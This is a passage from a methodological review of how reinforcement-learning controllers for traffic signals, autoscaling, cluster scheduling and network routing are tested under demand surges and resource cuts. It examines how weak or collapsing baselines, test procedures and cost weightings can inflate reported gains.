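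The losses are easier to judge against an ordinary controller, such as vehicle-actuated control. At demand level 2.0, IPPO trained at that level had 14% less queueing than actuated control, while IPPO trained at 1.0 had 43% more. In the other direction, a 10.4% loss turned IPPO's 7% lead over actuated control at level 1.0 into a 3% deficit. SelectLight trained at 1.0 still beat actuated control by 14% at level 2.0, partly because its optimiser makes new plans for the traffic it predicts and does not depend on the training level. The learned choice of plan also helped, since it led to 17% less queueing than a fixed rule that chose among plans from the same kind of optimiser.

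Luo and colleagues ran each test with eight random seeds, but the seeds vary only the simulated traffic. They appear to have trained each method only once per level, so the eight runs give little indication of how another training run would turn out. A loss of 2% or 3% could mean that the agent trained at the test level happened to turn out well. IPPO's 67.1% loss is far too large for variation in arrivals to explain, though a second agent trained at 1.0 might have done better or worse.

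### A single unseen pattern

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, kept the total volume nearly constant and changed where vehicles enter and leave a grid of nine junctions. Their baseline agent trained on one even pattern of 4,800 vehicles an hour. They then trained a second network to mix eight other patterns, each of 5,000 vehicles an hour, in the proportions that made the baseline's queues worst. They trained the baseline further on these mixtures and call the result a distributionally robust agent. They used a ninth pattern, derived from a well-known model of Sioux Falls, only for testing. On this pattern, the average number of queued vehicles was 65.7 with the baseline and 38.4 with the robust agent, a reduction of 42%.

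The Sioux Falls pattern was not an especially hard test. Even the baseline had shorter queues on it than on six of the robust agent's eight training patterns, none of which the baseline had trained on either. Across those eight, the robust agent's queues were on average 44% shorter than the baseline's, so it improved about as much on the unseen pattern as on the others. We should expect this if the robust agent had learned something broadly useful, but also if the baseline had simply needed more training. There is some evidence for the second explanation. The robust agent's queues were at least 20% shorter on all seven synthetic patterns, including one that is almost even, like the baseline's own training traffic. The baseline had also trained in 15-minute episodes, while the tests lasted an hour, long enough for queues to reach lengths it had rarely met.

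The follow-up study, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026), addresses one of these doubts by training the baselines on all eleven of its patterns in rotation. It tests four learning algorithms on a 25-junction grid and a 30-junction model of Monaco. PPO improved most. On the grid, retraining cut its average queue from 94.5 vehicles to 16.7, but the baseline's worst result there, a queue of 250, came on a pattern it had trained on. Like the autoscaling agents, the baseline had not mastered its training conditions, so much of the improvement does not come from better generalisation.

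Retraining also added 1,000 episodes of 1,320 decisions each to the initial million steps. If a step is one decision, this more than doubled the training. Comparing the retrained agent with one given the same extra training on the ordinary rotation would show how much the choice of hard mixtures contributed. Pei and colleagues leave longer baseline training and a comparison with established adaptive controllers to future work.

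They again withheld one pattern per network. All four algorithms improved on the withheld pattern in both networks. The researchers call this strong zero-shot generalisation in the abstract, but in the discussion they leave the reliability of the effect to further investigation. Testing one pattern can show that the improvement extends beyond the training set, but gives little evidence of how far. Even if the pattern were drawn at random from all those a city might produce, one success would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with success on as few as 5% of them. Repeating the test with ten random seeds makes the result for that pattern more precise but does not add a second pattern.

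### Training diversity and what can be compared

Across the studies, an agent trained on a narrow range of demand can do badly outside it, and wider or better-placed training usually helps, but the strength of the evidence varies. Only Kwesiga and colleagues varied the number of patterns while keeping the algorithm and the number of episodes fixed. Pei and colleagues changed both the amount of training and its content. Luo and colleagues trained each agent at a single demand level, so their results concern the choice of level more than the diversity of demand. For IPPO, the worst loss was 5.8% after training at 1.5, compared with 10.4% at 2.0 and 67.1% at 1.0. Varied training does not always prevent large losses. MetaLight trained on 25 scenarios and adapted to the test traffic, but still lost 22% in one of them.

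Widening the range of traffic volumes can also make learning harder. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* randomises only the turning ratios during training, because varying the volume makes the reward unstable and can mislead the agent. This seems reasonable for learning to share green time, but it gives the agent no practice with changes in volume, which hurt IPPO most.

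The published percentages cannot be ranked against each other, because each has a different baseline.

| Study | Demand change tested | Score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwesiga and colleagues | origin–destination pattern | delay per movement | actuated control tuned to the test |
| Taschin and colleagues | split, or volume | travel time | agent trained for the test |
| Luo and colleagues | volume | queueing | same method trained at the test level |
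| Pei and colleagues | split | queue length and speed | same agent before retraining |

A controller could look excellent in the last row and poor in the first if its earlier version was weak enough. The four studies also use different networks and simulators, and none reports how much results vary between training runs.

None of the four studies isolates a change in when vehicles arrive. Taschin and colleagues scatter arrivals at random over the hour, Pei and colleagues hold each test pattern fixed throughout, and Luo and colleagues name time-varying demand as future work. A stadium that empties in ten minutes could leave the hourly counts almost unchanged, and these experiments provide no evidence of how a frozen policy would perform in that case.

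## Resource cuts and whether the agent can observe them

The road experiments changed the traffic but not the junctions. In a resource cut, the same vehicles or requests arrive, but the system can serve fewer of them. As the single-server queue showed, a cut and a surge can raise the load equally. A controller may still have to handle them quite differently, because a cut can change what the controller's actions do, which actions are available, and what its observations mean.

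### Two slow servers

Suppose two servers each handle one request at a time and can process 100 a minute, and a total of 120 requests arrive each minute. Both servers run at 60% utilisation. A fault then halves their speed. Capacity drops from 200 to 100 requests a minute, the load rises from 60% to 120% of capacity, and the queue grows by 20 requests a minute.

An agent that observes only the arrival rate receives 120 both before and after the fault, so without memory it has no basis for acting differently. An agent that observes utilisation gets a clear signal when the reading jumps from 60% to 100%. Even the Kubernetes rule, with its 70% target, would respond well without any information about the cause. It would scale to three servers, which run at 80%, and then to four, which run at 60%.

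The rule would take the same two steps in a surge to 240 requests a minute, but after the fault each request takes 1.2 seconds to process instead of 0.6, however many servers share the work. The fault also produces a new combination of readings. If 120 arrivals a minute on two servers always came with 60% utilisation in training, a network that receives both arrivals and utilisation may have learned to rely on arrivals, and it will then respond too weakly to the fault.

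Now suppose one server fails completely and the other keeps its full speed. Capacity again falls to 100 requests a minute. If the monitoring software counts the failed server as idle, average utilisation falls to 50%. The Kubernetes rule would then leave the server count at two while the queue grew.

### Stated, inferable and hidden cuts

A cut is *stated* if the agent's observation includes the new limit or capacity. It is *inferable* if the observation omits that value but the cut's effects change what the agent observes. It is *hidden* if the agent's observations are the same with and without the cut, at least until it is too late to respond.

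These categories depend on the agent as well as the cut. The slow servers are an inferable cut for the agent that observes utilisation and a hidden one for the agent that observes only arrivals. The category can also change during an episode. A cut that limits an autoscaler to four replicas is hidden while only three are running. It becomes inferable once four are running and the agent requests a fifth but doesn't get it, provided that the agent retains the request in memory.

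If an agent fails after a stated cut, it had the relevant number and did not use it well. Often this is because the number never changed in training, so the agent could not learn what it meant. The number must also mean the same in the test as in training, which was doubtful for the rescaled deadlines in the caching study. Success is harder to interpret, since an agent that always keeps spare capacity may cope without using the number. A tester can check whether the agent uses it by changing the stated limit but not the real one. If the agent does use the number, its behaviour should change.

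Success after an inferable cut shows that the policy responds suitably to the symptoms, which it can do without identifying the cause, as the Kubernetes rule shows. An agent that fails may have missed the cut, detected it too late, or detected it and chosen the wrong response. The log of its actions after the cut would help to distinguish these cases.

If an agent cannot observe a resource cut, it cannot succeed by recognizing the cut. Either it had capacity to spare or its usual action happened to suit both conditions. Failure is only weak evidence that the training was poor, because even the best policy with the same observations could only have kept a reserve in advance. After such a failure, adding a sensor that detects the cut would probably help the operator more than retraining the agent.

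### Impossible targets and failed links

None of these interpretations applies if no policy could have succeeded. If the slow servers must answer every request within one second, adding servers will not help, because processing alone takes 1.2 seconds. If the operator has only two servers, the load stays at 1.2 whatever the agent does. A tester should work out what any policy could achieve after the cut before asking whether the agent noticed it.

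*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Routing in Eisenstein-Jacobi Interconnection Topologies* (2026) compares a learned router with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds a shortest working path around faults whenever one exists. If the algorithm finds no path, no router could have delivered the packet. It doesn't set an upper limit on throughput, because it plans for one flow at a time and several flows may crowd onto the same link. At lower loads, the learned router slightly exceeded the throughput of Dijkstra's algorithm.

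*Traffic engineering*, which divides traffic among the paths of a large network, has a similar problem with capacity. A common score is the *maximum link utilisation*, the traffic on the busiest link divided by that link's capacity. Suppose 10 gigabits a second are split 5, 3 and 2 across three separate paths with capacities of 10, 5 and 8. If the first path fails, a standard repair rule moves its traffic to the other two in proportion to their existing shares. They then carry 6 and 4, which puts the second path at 120% of its capacity. Sending 3.85 over the second path and 6.15 over the third would have put both at 77%, so the rule's score is 1.56 times the lowest possible.

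*Geminet* (2025) reports this kind of ratio for several traffic-engineering methods that use machine learning, though not reinforcement learning. An optimisation program finds the best score for each case, so the ratio leaves out congestion that no method could avoid. Geminet and an earlier method, HARP, take a failed link as a change in that link's capacity, so the cut is stated in their input. A third method, DOTE, relies on the proportional repair rule. When random links failed in GÉANT, a European research network, Geminet and HARP performed about equally well and both beat DOTE. We would expect this result if stating the cut helps, but the methods also differ in other ways.

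*LMTE* (2026), a method based on a language model, applies the proportional repair rule to both itself and its competitors. When the 18 most critical links failed one at a time, LMTE's average maximum link utilisation stayed between 1.6 and 1.75. The repair rule explains some of this stability, because it moves traffic after a failure regardless of what the model has learned.

Processing after the model's decision can also make a failure worse. According to *NeuroRisk* (2026), existing learned methods stay within capacity by dividing all allocations by the worst overload. In the example, the 120% load on one path would cut every flow by a sixth, including flows that never use that path. *NeuroRisk* also finds that these methods generally lack information about which failures might occur and how likely they are.

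An agent's input can show a resource cut but omit something the agent needs to respond to it. In *Adaptive SDN Autoscaling via Generalizable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With EAGLE*, Monaco, Sacco and colleagues (2026) trained agents to turn network switches on and off, saving power when traffic is low. The agents' input summarises a graph of the active devices and the traffic on each link. A failed switch disappears from the graph, but so does a switch that an agent has turned off. As described, the graph shows the lost capacity but not that the failed switch can no longer be turned on. Monaco and colleagues intend the agents to activate replacements after a failure, which is harder if the obvious replacement is the broken switch.

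### Blocked lanes

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-REX, a simulator that blocks lanes at random places and times. Drivers slow down near the obstruction, change lanes, and may take another route if they learn about it. A blocked lane therefore also changes demand, adding traffic at junctions along the diversion. Each agent observes the current signal phase and the traffic near its own junction, but is not told about the incident. At best, an agent can infer that a lane is blocked, and one several junctions away may be unable to detect it.

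Nguyen and colleagues trained agents with and without incidents, froze them, and tested each under both conditions. They conclude that training with incidents did not improve performance under incidents "without explicit incident-awareness". Another part of the study suggests that the lack of a signal announcing the incident is not the whole explanation. There, the learned controllers trained separately under each condition, and the table gives average travel times from their best stretch of training. The network is a grid of 16 junctions with two incidents in each hour-long episode.

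| Controller | No incidents (seconds) | With incidents (seconds) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 145 | 161 | 11% |
| IDQN (learned) | 146 | 192 | 32% |
| FMA2C (learned) | 216 | 234 | 9% |
| Fixed timetable | 205 | 214 | 5% |
| Random phases | 243 | 256 | 5% |

The greedy rule gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. Like IDQN, it receives no incident signal, but it matched IDQN in ordinary traffic and was 31 seconds faster with incidents. At least 31 of IDQN's 192 seconds were therefore avoidable without that signal, even though IDQN had trained with incidents. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the grid may favour simple rules. On a 21-junction network from Ingolstadt, IDQN was faster with incidents, taking 263 seconds compared with 334 for the greedy rule.

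The last column of the table is a poor measure of robustness. Choosing phases at random has one of the smallest increases because it doesn't respond to anything and already performs poorly without incidents. FMA2C, which groups junctions under regional "manager" agents, also has a small increase on the grid, but traffic was slower under it than under the fixed timetable, both with and without incidents.

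### Distilled controllers under a surge or a closure

In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether short, readable formulas cope with disturbances as well as neural networks do. They first trained a neural controller, the teacher. A language model then proposed formulas that score each signal phase from quantities such as queue length, and a search kept those that reproduced the teacher's choices and controlled traffic well. The resulting controller, the student, gives green to the phase with the highest score.

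Xie and colleagues froze both controllers and ran them in matched pairs, with the same network, traffic and random seed. One disturbance raised demand to 1.5 times its normal level for the middle fifth of the episode, and the other closed all entry lanes of the busiest approach for the same period. They tested each of six kinds of student on 70 cases, which combined seven road networks, five traffic flows and the two disturbances.

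| Teacher | Average reduction in travel time | Cases where the student matched or beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 0.66% | 35 of 70 |
| FRAP | 1.26% | 38 of 70 |
| MPLight | 1.19% | 40 of 70 |
| TinyLight | −0.15% | 32 of 70 |
| EcoLight, student may keep or switch phase | 1.07% | 30 of 70 |
| EcoLight, student may choose any phase | 2.66% | 48 of 70 |
| All | 1.12% | 223 of 420 |

The overall success rate is 53%, counting ties as successes. If the 420 cases were independent, the usual 95% interval would run from 48% to 58%, so chance alone could easily produce this result. But the cases are far from independent, because four of the five flows on each network are copies of the first with each vehicle's departure moved by up to a minute.

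The small excess over 50% comes entirely from the last EcoLight row. Without it, the students succeeded in 175 of 350 cases, exactly half. In that row the student can choose any phase, while the teacher can only keep the current phase or move to the next. The student's advantage may therefore come from its wider choice of actions rather than from a better response to disturbances.

Xie and colleagues fairly claim only that the students remain "broadly competitive" with their teachers. The comparison measures robustness relative to the teacher, and a weak teacher is easy to match. In ordinary traffic on the Manhattan network, CoLight's average travel time was 1,669 seconds, compared with 195 for MPLight. Students made for each traffic flow reduced CoLight's figure to 608 seconds, still about three times as long as MPLight's. The disturbance results include only relative changes, so they do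 not show whether either controller in a pair handled the disturbance well.

They also pool the surge with the closure, so a gain in one could offset a loss in the other. The closure is the more revealing test, because its effect depends on what the sensors record. Xie and colleagues accept only formulas whose score for a phase does not fall when demand for that phase rises. If the sensors still count a queue on the closed approach, such a formula may keep giving green to vehicles that cannot move. If the closure instead keeps vehicles out of the sensors' range, the approach looks empty and the formula gives green to other traffic. The second closure is much easier to handle, even though the same lanes are closed.

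### Agents that are told their budget

Language-model agents can be told their limit directly. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing code. In one group of experiments, each piece of code the agent runs uses one step. The prompt gives the total number of steps, and the agent learns after each step how many are left. Lamb and colleagues trained the larger model with budgets of 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps, under rewards that mostly penalised exceeding the budget, then tested it without further training on budgets from 4 to 36.

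On a harder set of tasks, which included unfamiliar apps, the share that the larger model completed within budget kept rising as the budget increased beyond 29 steps. An agent that ignored its budget would also score higher with a larger one, so the rise does not establish that this agent took the budget into account. Suppose an agent that ignores its budget always succeeds and is equally likely to need 8, 20 or 32 steps. It would finish within 10 steps a third of the time, within 29 steps two thirds of the time, and within 36 steps every time.

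The number of steps used is better evidence. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, agents trained with budget-based rewards generally used more steps when told they had more. An agent that received the same budget information but was trained only on task success used a fairly constant number. The stated budget therefore influenced behaviour, at least after training in which rewards depended on it.

An agent can ignore a larger budget and do as well as before, but a smaller budget may force it to work differently. The budget-trained agents adapted to smaller budgets partly by combining calls to the apps. Three of them averaged about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32, while the agent trained only on task success made about one throughout. These averages cover only episodes that finished within budget. A tight limit removes episodes with few calls per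 step, so selection may explain part of the difference. The prompt also advised the agents to combine calls, and 10 steps was a training budget, so this is not evidence about unfamiliar cuts.

Lamb and colleagues also tested the agents on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks, with budgets of 2 to 14 steps, some below the training minimum of 10 and none above the training maximum. The better budget-trained agents generally completed more tasks within budget than the untrained model and the agent trained only on task success. They may have adapted to the smaller limits or just learned to finish in fewer steps whatever the limit. Giving the agents different stated budgets while enforcing the same cutoff would help separate these explanations. Some failures at the lowest budgets were probably unavoidable, since a task that requires reading two results in turn before acting cannot be completed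 in two steps.

The total budget in these tests stayed fixed during each episode, so the agents could plan around it from the first step. Lamb and colleagues leave budgets that change mid-episode to future work. An autoscaler that loses half its servers during a surge has already made decisions based on the old capacity, and may have a backlog to clear before any new plan can help.

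## How the comparator and the test settings decide the result

Most of the experiments so far judge an agent by its lead over one other controller, at one or two sizes of disturbance, and both choices can decide the outcome. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar tested three well-known learned controllers under conditions that live services often face. They then varied the comparator, the size of the disturbance and the mode of testing to see which results still held.

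### Nine predictions about three controllers

DeepRM chooses which waiting jobs to start on a shared cluster. Decima divides processing units, called executors, among jobs made of several dependent stages. *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) presents the third controller, which adjusts the number and size of a service's containers. Each controller was compared with a hand-written rule that came with its released code. DeepRM's rule, Tetris\*, packs jobs into the free capacity. Decima's rule gives each job a fixed share of the executors, and the rule for the Rossi autoscaler adds or removes capacity when utilisation crosses a threshold.

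Khilji and colleagues applied three disturbances. In one, both controllers acted on outdated readings. The autoscaler's were 10 seconds old, a delay based on monitoring data from Google's Borg clusters. In another, the workload contained more very large jobs. The third was an adversarial attack that made small changes to the learned controller's inputs, meant to corrupt its decisions, while the comparator received the true values.

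For each of the nine combinations, they predicted that the learned controller would degrade more than its comparator. They *pre-registered* the predictions by fixing the comparator, the score, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test in a dated document before running the disturbed tests. Pre-registration stops researchers from trying several disturbance sizes and reporting the one that suits their argument.

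Each combination had 30 paired runs, with the same workload for both controllers. The result is the average of

Δ = comparator's score − learned controller's score

Lower is better for all three scores, so a positive Δ means that the learned controller did better. Because each of the nine tests could give a false positive, the study uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by 9, the next smallest by 8, and so on.

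| Controller and score | No disturbance | Outdated readings | Heavy-tailed workload | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, mean slowdown of jobs | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima, mean completion time | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Rossi autoscaler, weighted cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |

A negative Δ would have confirmed a prediction, but Δ was positive for seven of the nine predictions. The two confirmed predictions both concern the Rossi autoscaler, which was already losing before any disturbance.

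The predictions concern a change in relative performance, but the test checks only whether the agent is ahead of its comparator after the disturbance. DeepRM started 24.5 points ahead and could have lost almost all of that lead without confirming a prediction. The Rossi autoscaler started 85.8 units behind, so its two predictions would have come true even if the disturbances had had no effect. Subtracting the undisturbed Δ gives a measure closer to the original claim. By that measure, the autoscaler lost another 20.2 units under the heavy-tailed workload and 5.2 under adversarial inputs. DeepRM lost 0.9 points under adversarial inputs, well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

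Khilji and colleagues argue that the count of seven failures is uninformative because the comparisons behind it are uninformative, and they don't conclude from it that learned controllers are robust. The outdated readings are the clearest example, because the learned controller did better in all three systems but for a different reason each time.

### A threshold rule with old information

Suppose a service has enough work to keep three replicas fully busy. Once a second, a rule adds a replica if utilisation is above 70% and removes one if it is below 50%. If the service starts with four replicas, they run at 75%, so the rule adds a fifth. Utilisation then falls to 60%, and the rule makes no further changes.

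If the readings are 10 seconds old, the rule keeps receiving 75% after it has added the fifth replica. It adds another every second and reaches its maximum of ten before any reading reflects its first action. The readings then show far too much capacity, so the rule removes replicas every second until only one is left, with three times the work it can handle. Once the readings show the overload, the cycle repeats.

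The thresholds in this example are invented, but the rule bundled with the Rossi autoscaler behaved much the same way. With a 10-second lag, it swung between its lowest and highest replica counts, and the load repeatedly reached about three times capacity. This is *comparator collapse*, in which the disturbance makes the comparator fail, so the agent gains a large lead even if it does not cope well itself.

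Khilji and colleagues then replaced the bundled rule with one that follows the Kubernetes specification, including the 10% tolerance and the five-minute scale-down wait that Zhang and colleagues' rule lacked. Kubernetes describes both settings as ways to prevent "flapping", where the replica count keeps fluctuating. The autoscaler's lead under lag fell from 965 cost units to 23.

| Condition | Δ against the bundled rule | Δ against the Kubernetes-style rule | Bundled rule's cost minus the Kubernetes-style rule's |
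|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 | −54.2 |
| Readings 10 seconds old | +965.1 | +23.0 | +942.1 |
| Heavy-tailed workload | −106.0 | −52.4 | −53.6 |
| Adversarial inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 | −54.2 |

The bundled rule was a weak comparator only under the lag. In every other condition, its cost was about 54 units lower than that of the Kubernetes-style rule, as the last column shows (calculated here by subtraction). A researcher who chose the better of the two rules on undisturbed traffic would therefore have picked the bundled rule, which collapsed under the lag.

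The column also shows which conclusions depend on the comparator. Under the heavy-tailed workload, the autoscaler worsened by 20.2 units relative to one rule and 20.8 relative to the other. Because these figures nearly agree, the loss is much more credible than the gain under lag, which was 1,051 units relative to the bundled rule and 55 relative to the Kubernetes-style one.

Even the remaining lead of 23 depends on the rule's settings. Khilji and colleagues tried target utilisations of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, each with and without the five-minute wait. Under lag, the autoscaler won at three of the eight settings, by at most 62 units, and lost at the other five. Its three wins came at cautious settings, where the rule keeps more spare capacity and so has higher replica costs.

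The study attributes the lack of oscillation to the tolerance and the five-minute wait. But removing the wait did not make the Kubernetes-style rule collapse, and at a 50% target it improved the rule's result enough to turn the autoscaler's lead of 23 into a loss. The rule's 15-second interval between decisions may matter more. It is longer than the lag, so each decision uses a reading taken after the previous decision took effect. If that explains the result, a lag of 30 seconds would be a much harder test for this rule.

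### Frozen and online versions of the same autoscaler

The results above come from a version of the Rossi autoscaler that learns while it runs, so its lead under lag is not a zero-shot result.

Khilji and colleagues also tested a frozen version of the autoscaler. Under the same lag, it did 233.7 units worse than the bundled rule, whereas the online version had done 965.1 units better. If the rule's cost was the same in both tests, freezing raised the autoscaler's cost by about 1,200 units.

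Much of this difference is unrelated to the lag. Without any disturbance, the frozen version had a cost of 608.9 and the online version 204.1. Khilji and colleagues had decided to test only systems that reproduced their published performance, so they set the frozen results aside and kept the online version. That is reasonable for judging the published system, but it leaves no good zero-shot measurement of this autoscaler, because the frozen policy already performed poorly before the readings became outdated.

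### Actions that no longer apply

DeepRM's large lead under outdated readings comes instead from how the test handled outdated decisions that could no longer be carried out, for instance because the chosen job had already started. The test procedure did nothing for those steps. This happened to Tetris\* in 68.6% of the disturbed steps, so the packing rule packed nothing for most of the test and its backlog grew.

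An alternative procedure replaces an impossible choice with the first waiting job that fits. Under this procedure, Tetris\* remained competent, and DeepRM's lead fell by 63%, from 195.7 to about 72. DeepRM still led at every lag tested, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but most of the original lead came from how the test handled impossible choices.

A lead of 72 is still about three times the undisturbed lead of 24.5, but that doesn't necessarily mean DeepRM tolerates outdated readings especially well. The delays may have lengthened the queues and magnified an unchanged difference, as the surge did for the wasteful server.

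### Decima's reversal and a second scheduler

Decima's result does not obviously depend on a collapsing comparator or on impossible actions. At the main pre-registered lag, it finished jobs 24% to 40% faster than the fixed-share rule and won all 30 runs. In a pre-registered sweep over other lags, Decima won at every setting except a quarter of the main lag, where the fixed-share rule won 24 of the 30 runs (adjusted p = 0.003).

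It would be odd for a small delay to harm Decima while a larger one helps it. Khilji and colleagues checked the code that generates the delays for rounding errors and found none. But each setting draws its own random disturbance, so the results do not trace a smooth response to increasing delay, and the reversal could come from the particular disturbance drawn. Repeating the small-delay test with new draws would help settle this. If the study had pre-registered only the smaller delay, it would have reported a significant confirmation of its prediction.

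Khilji and colleagues also compared Decima with a second scheduler, which accounts for dependencies between stages and always works on the job with the least remaining work. Decima's mean completion time was lower in all four conditions, by about 140,000 units without disturbance, 1.8 million with outdated readings, 410,000 with the heavier workload and 150,000 with adversarial inputs.

The results suggest that this scheduler is weaker than the fixed-share rule, although the paper calls it stronger. Decima's leads over the fixed-share rule in the three disturbed conditions (716,396; 8,044; and 2,001) were smaller than its leads over this scheduler. If both sets of runs used the same units and workloads, this scheduler took longer than the fixed-share rule in all three conditions.

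*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, the original Decima study, offers a likely reason. It tested a similar rule that gives every available executor to the smallest job. Splitting one job across so many executors adds overhead, which increases the total work and causes a backlog. Decima's four wins show that it beats another plausible scheduler, but probably not a better one.

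### Heavier-tailed workloads and other traffic shifts

Only one of the three disturbances, the heavy-tailed workload, changes the traffic. Khilji and colleagues changed the job durations for DeepRM and the Rossi autoscaler from an exponential to a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. If the two distributions have the same mean, about 0.6% of Pareto jobs last more than ten times the average, compared with 0.005% of exponential jobs.

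Such rare jobs can dominate the result. In a single-server queue with random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to the mean of the squared service time, which is infinite for this Pareto distribution. A finite test still produces a finite average, but that average depends heavily on the few longest jobs that happened to occur.

DeepRM's lead over Tetris\* grew from 24.5 to 91.8. DeepRM may have handled the large jobs better, but the lead would have grown just as much if both controllers' slowdowns had increased by a factor of 3.7. The Rossi autoscaler fell further behind both of its comparators, by similar amounts. This is the best evidence in the study for the original prediction, although the autoscaler was still learning during the test.

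For Decima, Khilji and colleagues changed the mix of jobs to resemble the larger ones in a trace from Alibaba's production clusters. Decima did better by 8,044 on average, but a few runs with very large differences account for this. It won only 16 of the 30 runs and the median difference is close to zero, so there is little sign that either controller had the advantage in a typical run. The adjusted p-value is 0.033 with the one-sided test the study used and about 0.066 with a two-sided one.

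The original Decima study contains a more conventional surge test, which shows how much the result can depend on the comparator. One agent trained on jobs that arrived every 75 seconds on average, and in the test they arrived every 45 seconds, a 67% increase in demand. The table gives average completion times in seconds.

| Controller | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rule | 91.2 | 23.5 |
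| Decima trained at 45 seconds | 65.4 | 28.7 |
| Decima trained at 75 seconds | 104.8 | 37.6 |
| Decima trained on a mixture from 42 to 75 seconds | 82.3 | 31.2 |
| Same mixture, with the arrival interval as an input | 76.6 | 33.4 |

The agent trained on lighter demand took 15% longer than the tuned rule, so the study concludes that it generalised poorly. But in the study's experiments on a real cluster, the tuned rule was the only baseline that could keep up with this level of demand. The other baselines' backlogs would have kept growing, so the same agent might well have looked like a clear success against any of them, even though its transfer loss would still have been 60%.

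The agents trained on the mixture beat the tuned rule by 10% and 16%. At 45 seconds, the test workload lies inside their training range, so their results measure interpolation, even though the study calls the workload unseen.

### What a weighted cost leaves out

The Rossi autoscaler's cost function has three terms with fixed weights: 0.90 for missing the response-time target, 0.09 for the resources in use, and 0.01 for reconfiguring the service. A controller can therefore reconfigure constantly with almost no penalty to its score.

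That is what the learned controller did. Without any disturbance, it made roughly 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, while the bundled rule made 56, a 27-fold difference. If each counts as one unit before weighting, the extra 1,444 add only about 14 units to the learned controller's cost. At a weight of 0.30 they would add about 433. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight to that level, the bundled rule's lead grew from 99 units to 487. (They give the undisturbed lead as 99 in this analysis and as 85.8 elsewhere.)

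The winner was the same at every weight tested, so the weights affected only the margin here. A single cost figure would not show the reconfigurations, which matter to an operator because starting a container takes time and can interrupt service.

The weights in the cost function also affect what a controller learns. In *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment*, Rossi trained two autoscalers, one that stored its estimates in a table and one that used a neural network. The cost had one weight for slow responses and another for resources. With all the weight on slow responses, the neural network exceeded the response limit 1.05% of the time and the table 3.15%. With equal weights, the neural network exceeded it 39.23% of the time and the table 13.26%.

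Which learner has fewer slow responses depends on the weighting, partly because the weighting changes how many replicas each one runs. The network averaged 6.63 replicas to the table's 4.17 under the first weighting, and 3.58 to the table's 5.13 under the second. Ranking the learners by slow responses or replica count alone would miss the trade-off between the two.

### How far the re-evaluation reaches

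The study covers three systems, all from 2019 or earlier, and two of them, DeepRM and Decima, share some authors. The systems are influential, but their results cannot establish how often newer controllers benefit from weak comparators.

All the tests also took place in simulators that leave out effects such as competition between programs for the same machine. Khilji and colleagues argue that this does not undermine their comparisons, because both controllers face the same simulated conditions. That is true for rankings inside the simulator, but in a live service the missing effects could reduce one controller's performance more than the other's. For example, if reconfiguring briefly slows a service, a controller that reconfigures 1,500 times will slow it more often than one that reconfigures 56 times.

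They attribute the weak comparisons to publication incentives that reward gains over convenient baselines. Their tests show that some comparisons are weak, but not why researchers made them. The published evaluation of the Rossi autoscaler never used the bundled threshold rule, so its designers did not claim the misleading lead of 965 units. Decima's designers compared it with seven baselines and carefully tuned the best one. The weaker comparison arose because the released code omits that tuned baseline.

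### Safeguards

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a baseline should receive at least as much tuning as the method under test, and the report of an experiment should state the tuning budget. The rule that came closest to Decima shows how much one setting can matter. It gives job i a share of the executors equal to

T_i^α / Σ T_j^α, summed over all current jobs j

where T_i is the total work in job i. With 50 executors and two jobs of 10 and 90 units, α = 1 gives them 5 and 45 executors, α = 0 gives each 25, and α = −1 gives them 45 and 5. The original study tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 for each experiment and usually found the best near −1. This tuned rule was 11% better than equal shares, while α = 1 was worse than equal shares. An agent could therefore beat "weighted fair scheduling" easily or only with difficulty, depending on α.

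The Rossi autoscaler's comparator was the cheaper rule until the readings became outdated, so tuning on undisturbed traffic would not have exposed the problem. A tester therefore needs to run several comparators in each condition and use the best, as Hè and colleagues do for congestion control. With logs of the comparator's actions, the tester could also see whether it had collapsed into swinging between extremes or doing nothing. Production settings are a sensible starting point, and the rule with such settings in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark was cheaper than PPO and SAC on every workload.

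A sweep over disturbance sizes shows the range over which a result holds. The bundled threshold rule remained competitive with delays of up to 2 seconds but fell far behind at 5 seconds and above, so a single test at 2 seconds would have led to a very different conclusion from one at 10. The Kubernetes-style rule stayed within about 101 units of the autoscaler over the whole range. Testers should choose the range in advance from conditions that operators meet, and report every point in it. They should include runs that never finish, as happened to DeepRM at the most severe adversarial setting, because omitting them would remove the hardest cases from the average.

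Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting service-level violations, reconfigurations, overload peaks and the slowest response times separately. An operator who cares more about stability than about the price of replicas can then weight these scores differently without repeating the experiment.

Before testing an agent under a shift, the tester should check that it reproduces its published performance without the shift. DeepRM passed this check with a mean slowdown of 36.5, compared with 61.0 for Tetris\*. The online Rossi autoscaler matched all six published measures to within 0.36%. Its frozen version failed the check, so a poor result under lag would be weak evidence about the effect of lag.

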